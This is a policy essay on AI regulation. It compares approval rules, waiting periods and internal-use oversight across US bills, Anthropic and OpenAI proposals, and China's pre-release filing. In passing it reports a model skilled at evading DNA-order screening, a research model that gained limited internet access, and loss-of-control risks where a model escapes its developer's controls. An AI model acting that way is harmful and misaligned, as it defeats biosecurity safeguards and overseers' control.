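Screening DNA orders is a defence against biological attacks. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Nearly every company has to screen, because if 19 out of 20 do, a determined buyer will look for the one that doesn't. Screening also has to improve as models do. GPT-6.2 Astra was already good at getting around it when tested without safeguards, and an open-weight model with similar skill would have no provider to block the attempt.

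Fraud defences can be much simpler. A bank can hold a large first payment to a new recipient for a day, or call the customer on a number it already has. These steps work even if the fraudster's messages are perfect, because they don't depend on anyone spotting a fake. They also delay honest customers, so banks have to decide which payments justify the delay.

AI also creates new things to defend. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. A water company that relies on a model needs a way to keep the water running if the model fails or its supplier withdraws it.

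The main objection is that some defences take longer to put in place than the warning lasts. Four months is plenty for a software company that repairs flaws in two weeks, but too short for the move to post-quantum cryptography, even at Anthropic and OpenAI. The problem may be worse in biology, because an engineered disease could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine.

Kapoor and colleagues still seem right that these defences have been neglected, because most of them would be worth having even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Governments can start now on the defences that take longest to build, years before they know which model will make them necessary. Where no defence could be ready in time, the only chance to prevent the harm is before the developer publishes the weights.

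## Should the law require approval or a waiting period?

No US law requires developers to get permission before they release a frontier model, and Executive Order 14409 states that it does not create such a requirement. In early December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require a developer to get approval before each release of an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime.

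Anthropic wants the law to make developers wait two or three months before using a new model to help build the next one. They could sell the new model during that time.

### How does each legal design cope with a short release interval?

| Design | What the developer must do | If it wants to launch after 45 days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Wait for a yes | The launch waits for officials | A slow agency holds up harmless models |
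| Notice with a right to object | Announce the launch in advance | It launches unless officials object in time | Busy officials let dangerous models through |
| Fixed waiting period | Wait a set number of days | The launch waits if the period is longer | Waiting by itself tests nothing |
| Rules from internal use | Give notice or assess risks when staff start using the model | Officials have up to 45 days | "Internal use" is hard to define |
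| Continuous access | Let official testers work inside the company | Testers already know the model | Testers may have no power to stop it |
| Regulation of the company | Keep its safety and security practices up to standard | The launch date changes nothing | One unusually dangerous model may slip through |

Requiring approval best protects the time officials have for review, because a developer that finishes early still has to wait for an answer. The drawback is delay whenever the agency is slow. Supporters often compare models to aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. An agency reviewing models in 45 days would have to work at least 40 times faster.

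If officials have only a right to object, a release can go ahead unless they use it. In the United States, for example, a company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plan with the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. This approach suits a field in which most launches are harmless. But if a model is due for release 45 days after internal use begins, the developer would have to give 30 days' notice by day 15, when it may not yet know much about the model.

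The starting point of a fixed waiting period matters as much as its length. Suppose the law requires 60 days and a developer would otherwise launch 45 days after first internal use. If the 60 days start at first internal use, the launch is delayed by 15 days. If they start after 30 days of testing, it is delayed by 45. Officials learn nothing in either case unless the law also gives them access to the model.

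Some existing rules already apply before release. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ training calculations. That can be long before release, but the notice contains little information about what the model can do. Recital 97 also excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to its products and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model its engineers use only for research. California's summaries of the risks from internal use have no such exclusion, but they are only quarterly.

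Testers with continuous access don't have to spend days waiting for an account and learning how a model works. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to staff from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. These evaluators can warn Anthropic on the first day of internal use, but Anthropic still decides how to respond.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating the company instead of the model. Their rules would apply to developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger, and that many of the risks come from what a company does before it has a finished product. A regulator could inspect the company's security, internal access rules and staffing at any time, so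 a shorter release interval wouldn't reduce its opportunities to inspect. But a well-run company can still train a model with a skill that nobody expected, so this design works better if the regulator can also stop a particular model.

### What does China require before release?

China has had something close to an approval rule since August 15, 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. Before offering the public a service that can influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is legally a filing, but a company can't properly launch the service until the regulator accepts it.

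The company submits its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A 2024 technical standard, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, set the pass marks:

- Reviewers check at least 4,000 pieces of training data and find at least 96% acceptable.
- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers are acceptable.
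- It refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse.
- It refuses no more than 5% of a similar sample that it should answer.

The last test is a good idea that American proposals could copy, because it stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything. But the pass marks are far too low for the worst harms. A model could answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. The standard's 31 risks are also mostly about content, such as political subversion, discrimination and false information, and don't include the ability to break into a network.

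The measures set no deadline for the regulator's decision. Algorithm registration, a separate process, has a limit of 30 working days once the paperwork is complete. In 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of that year.

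These months of waiting haven't stopped Chinese developers from releasing models often. Moonshot launched Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. Either new versions clear review faster than new services, or companies prepare their filings while still training the models. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't slow internal research.

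China's experience shows that a government can run a pre-release check on hundreds of services without ending competition. It is weak evidence about whether officials could test models for hacking or biological abilities, since those tests need far more time and skill than checking answers against a list of banned topics.

### How did Anthropic's proposals change in 2026?

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed modelling AI law on the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also left open the possibility of stricter rules if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

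By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress with a much narrower power to block. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the fullest account. The government could act only if a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. The reported list no longer included automated research.

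Amodei (2026) went further still in a November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace progress as a whole.

| | June proposal | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An agency or authorised private evaluators | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside the company |
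| Reason to block | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent risk of mass harm from three causes | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who blocks | The government | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, through a defined process |
| What they can block | Release | Release or use | Release, training and internal use |

The change in the last row matters most for a short release interval. Under the June proposal, officials would have acted when a developer wanted to release a model. Under the November proposal, the developer would assess the risks each time it began training or internal use of a new frontier model, so officials could intervene months earlier.

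The October draft would work poorly with short intervals. Evaluators would test a developer and its models periodically, but the reported terms don't require a test before each release. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce, which would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, DC, to issue an order. If the assessment ended on day 40 of a 45-day interval, Commerce might hear on day 43 and have two days to get the order.

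It is also unclear how likely the damage must be to meet the threshold. A model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage creates an expected loss of $2 billion, but a court might not consider such unlikely damage imminent. Bot Mutiny notes that none of the incidents AI companies disclosed over the summer appears to have caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A judge could therefore find it difficult to decide whether a model meets the threshold.

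Anthropic also seems to have changed its position on state laws. The October draft would have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The two positions could be consistent if the overridden rules are among the exceptions, but a state legislator would reasonably ask Anthropic which state rules it still wants to override.

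### What did Anthropic delay?

By November 30, Anthropic had delayed a training run, a product and its employees' access, but not for the same reason. News reports that day disagreed about which of the three it had delayed.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay will last until at least January.

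Johnson instead ties the six weeks to a model's release and to limits on employees' use of it. The passages he quotes from the essay describe two other delays. Anthropic paused general releases while it improved its misuse classifiers, and it limited internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Of the three, the limit on internal use is closest to what an internal-use law would require. It shows that a company can keep developing a model while restricting how its own staff use it. It is unclear from the essay how long this limit lasted or how many employees kept their access.

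Anthropic also promised not to use a model that advances the frontier in research meant to make later models more capable for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei presents this as an experiment. For a legal requirement, he would start with perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen the period substantially.

The wait is meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. It gives people time to study each model before it helps build another, but hospitals and banks get no extra time before the model goes on sale.

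### Are 14 or 90 days long enough?

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would double their speed. During a 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken 7 days with the new model, so they lose 7 days. The table shows the loss for other hypothetical speed-ups.

| Researchers' speed with the new model | Time lost in a 14-day wait | Time lost in a 90-day wait |
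|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1 day | 8 days |
| 50% faster | 5 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Four times as fast | 11 days | 68 days |

The rule has the advantage that it barely slows a developer while AI contributes little to research, and slows the developer more as AI takes over more of the work. A limit on computing power or a ban on release doesn't adjust in this way.

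Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much more detailed model to estimate the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. He estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

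The six-week pretraining delay gains only two or three days in his model, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run in January with better methods. All these estimates are medians with very wide ranges, but it seems plausible that a modest rule that applies to every model does more than one conspicuous pause.

Lifland likes the idea and wants a longer wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. Even if all work ceased during each wait, the company would gain only

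6 × 14 = 84 days.

The same calculation with 90-day waits gives 540 days, about a year and a half. Whether that is enough depends on how much safety research people could complete in that time, which nobody knows. Häggström's main objection is that a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that careful developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states would build it first if those developers stopped.

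A waiting period is also easier to evade than it looks. It would cover a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make several small improvements that each fall below that threshold. Because training has no clear end point, a company could also start the waiting period with an early version and keep improving the model. Evaluators inside the company could check for both tactics if they can see which models its researchers use. They would also have to decide whether an experiment aims at safety or capability, even though much engineering work serves both.

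If developers keep finishing models every ten weeks or so, a 90-day wait on one model would still be running when the next was ready. Researchers would always be working with a model at least one generation old. Supporters may want that result, but Congress should understand it before requiring a wait.

### What has OpenAI promised to do voluntarily?

OpenAI has set up internal reviews that resemble an approval system, except that the company reviews its own models. Its rules, as described in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company also writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that a model is safe enough for the next step.

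The first of these reviews happens before internal use, unlike the MONITOR Act's approval. OpenAI can also stop the output of a running job within 35 seconds of an order to halt, far faster than any agency could act. The company had reason to want that ability, since it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access.

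The weakness is that OpenAI can waive or rewrite its own rules. A reviewer who works for the company may also hesitate to delay a launch that colleagues have promised to customers. A law could keep the reviews and add an outside reviewer, perhaps by requiring the developer to send each safety case to a regulator before staff start using the model and giving the regulator ten days to object. This would take little time because officials would be checking documents that the company already produces.

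Lotz reports that OpenAI has echoed Amodei's call for guardrails. Support from both Anthropic and OpenAI makes a law more likely, though each company will probably prefer one that resembles what it already does.

### Which bills has Congress considered?

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft published in June 2026 by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would not have required approval. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before deploying it, report accidents, and submit to audits by government-licensed organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

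The audits would have taken place twice a year. If a developer releases a model 45 days after first using it internally, the chance that a scheduled audit falls within that period is 45 ÷ 182, or about 25%. About three out of four such models would reach the public without an audit during that period, so oversight would have depended mainly on the reports before deployment.

The 269-page draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer groups objected, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Conservatives also disliked the freeze, which Representative Chip Roy of Texas called a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained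 the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On July 23, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft. Its requirements are tiered by developer size. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers would have to publish frameworks and report incidents, and only the very largest would have to hire licensed auditors. Routine releases would need no permission, although Commerce would have emergency powers.

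A separate Senate draft bill in September would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). Bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

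By early December, Congress had three serious proposals: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a change Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. They consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive and say MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

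That comparison is fair to a point, but a statute could add the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that the current review lacks.

### Would these rules help China overtake the United States?

By most estimates, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months. A rule that delayed American developers by two months, but not Chinese developers, would erase half of a four-month lead or a third of a six-month one. That loss would matter, and it could grow with each new generation of models.

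China wouldn't simply gain the time the United States loses, however. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training on their answers, so slower American progress probably slows them too. A rule that delays research use but not sales would lose some of this effect, because rivals could copy a model before its own developer is allowed to use it for research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. These are mainly tighter controls on advanced chips, which Congress could pass together with a waiting period.

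Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, so no American lead is long enough and only an international agreement would work. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

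The disagreement is mostly about how long safety work will take. If it needs an extra three months, a domestic rule could provide that time and still leave the United States ahead. The choice between a 14-day and a 90-day wait hardly matters if the work needs ten years. Officials could reduce the harm from a wrong estimate by letting the agency shorten the wait when a foreign competitor is close and lengthen it when a model is dangerous.

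### Would they protect the largest developers?

A company with thousands of employees can hire lawyers and testers more easily than a start-up can. An approval rule could also give established developers a say in what "safe" means, since they have most of the expertise. Anthropic's October draft invites this suspicion because Anthropic would itself have to obey the law.

Thresholds remove much of the burden on small companies. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt from all the duties in the Great American AI Act. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a new company could raise $5 billion, sell nothing and train one of the most powerful models in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover that company and still exempt a start-up that adapts somebody else's model.

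A waiting period on research use burdens the leading developers most, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A company a few months behind could use its own newest model at once. In this respect the waiting period works against the company that proposed it, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to shut out competitors.

### Can the US government require permission to release a model?

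The First Amendment makes it very difficult for the US government to require approval before publication, a requirement courts call a prior restraint. For AI models, the question is whether releasing one counts as speech.

American courts have decided related cases about software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the government couldn't require a licence to publish encryption source code. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but never issued a new one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, while accepting that the government has more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

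It is harder to argue that weights are speech than that source code is, because people can read and discuss source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers in the same way. Still, a developer that publishes weights for other researchers has a better free-speech argument than one that sells access to a hosted model. Whether a model's answers are speech is a separate question. In a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that she wasn't prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

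The reason for the rule would also matter. Officials who refused approval because a model could hack into hospital computer systems would be regulating what the model can do. If they refused because of its political answers, as China's regulator can, they would almost certainly lose in court.

Even a valid approval rule would need safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the government must decide quickly, that a judge must hear the case promptly, and that the government must carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's October draft comes close to meeting these requirements, because Commerce would have to convince a judge before it could stop a release. An approval law without a deadline would be much more vulnerable. The waiting period on research use is probably the safest of the proposals, since it limits what a company does in its own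 laboratory and lets it publish whatever it likes.

### Could a regulator keep up?

An approval rule creates a queue. Suppose an agency has one team and each review takes 30 days, so it can finish about 12 a year. If developers submit 18 models, six are still waiting at the end of the year, and the last of them won't get an answer for another 180 days. A second team would clear the queue, but the agency would have to hire it before the models arrived and compete for staff with the companies that build them.

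CAISSI probably couldn't run such a system soon, given its small budget and changes of leadership. Licensed private evaluators could add capacity much faster, which is why several proposals rely on them, but developers would choose and pay them. In the October draft, the payment couldn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign evaluators to developers and collect the fees itself. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the head of the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent the auditors are, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

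The administration is acting without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4, 2026, that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline will be an early test of whether enough qualified auditors exist.

If the agency has too few reviewers, an approval rule would block harmless models, which hurts developers, while a notice rule would let dangerous models through, which hurts everyone else. A law could combine the two by requiring approval only for models that exceed a danger threshold in an initial test. The agency would then use its 12 reviews a year on the models most likely to need them.

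### Would developers keep their best models to themselves?

A rule that applies only when a model is released gives developers a reason not to release their best ones. A company could use its strongest model to write software, trade shares or design the next model, and sell the public a weaker one that passes review easily. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which shows that a model can be valuable without general release. Anthropic did this out of caution, but another company could do the same to avoid a review.

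Commercial pressure limits this, since training a frontier model is very expensive and most developers need customers to pay for it. The pressure weakens as models become better at research, because a company may then gain more from a private head start than from a few months of sales.

Applying the rules from a model's first internal use removes the incentive to hide it but creates two problems. Anthropic discovered much of Mythos Preview's worst behaviour only because its staff were using the model. If staff had to wait 60 days for approval, they would find such faults 60 days later. Regulators would also have to define internal use so that a researcher running a ten-minute test doesn't need a permit.

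The rule could depend on what the model is allowed to do inside the company. A few researchers could run it in a sandbox after notifying the regulator. The developer would need to complete a risk assessment before letting hundreds of employees use the model or letting it change the company's code. The regulator would have a short time to object before the model could start training runs or direct other AI systems, because these uses could do the most damage while the public still knows nothing about the model. Testing would continue throughout.
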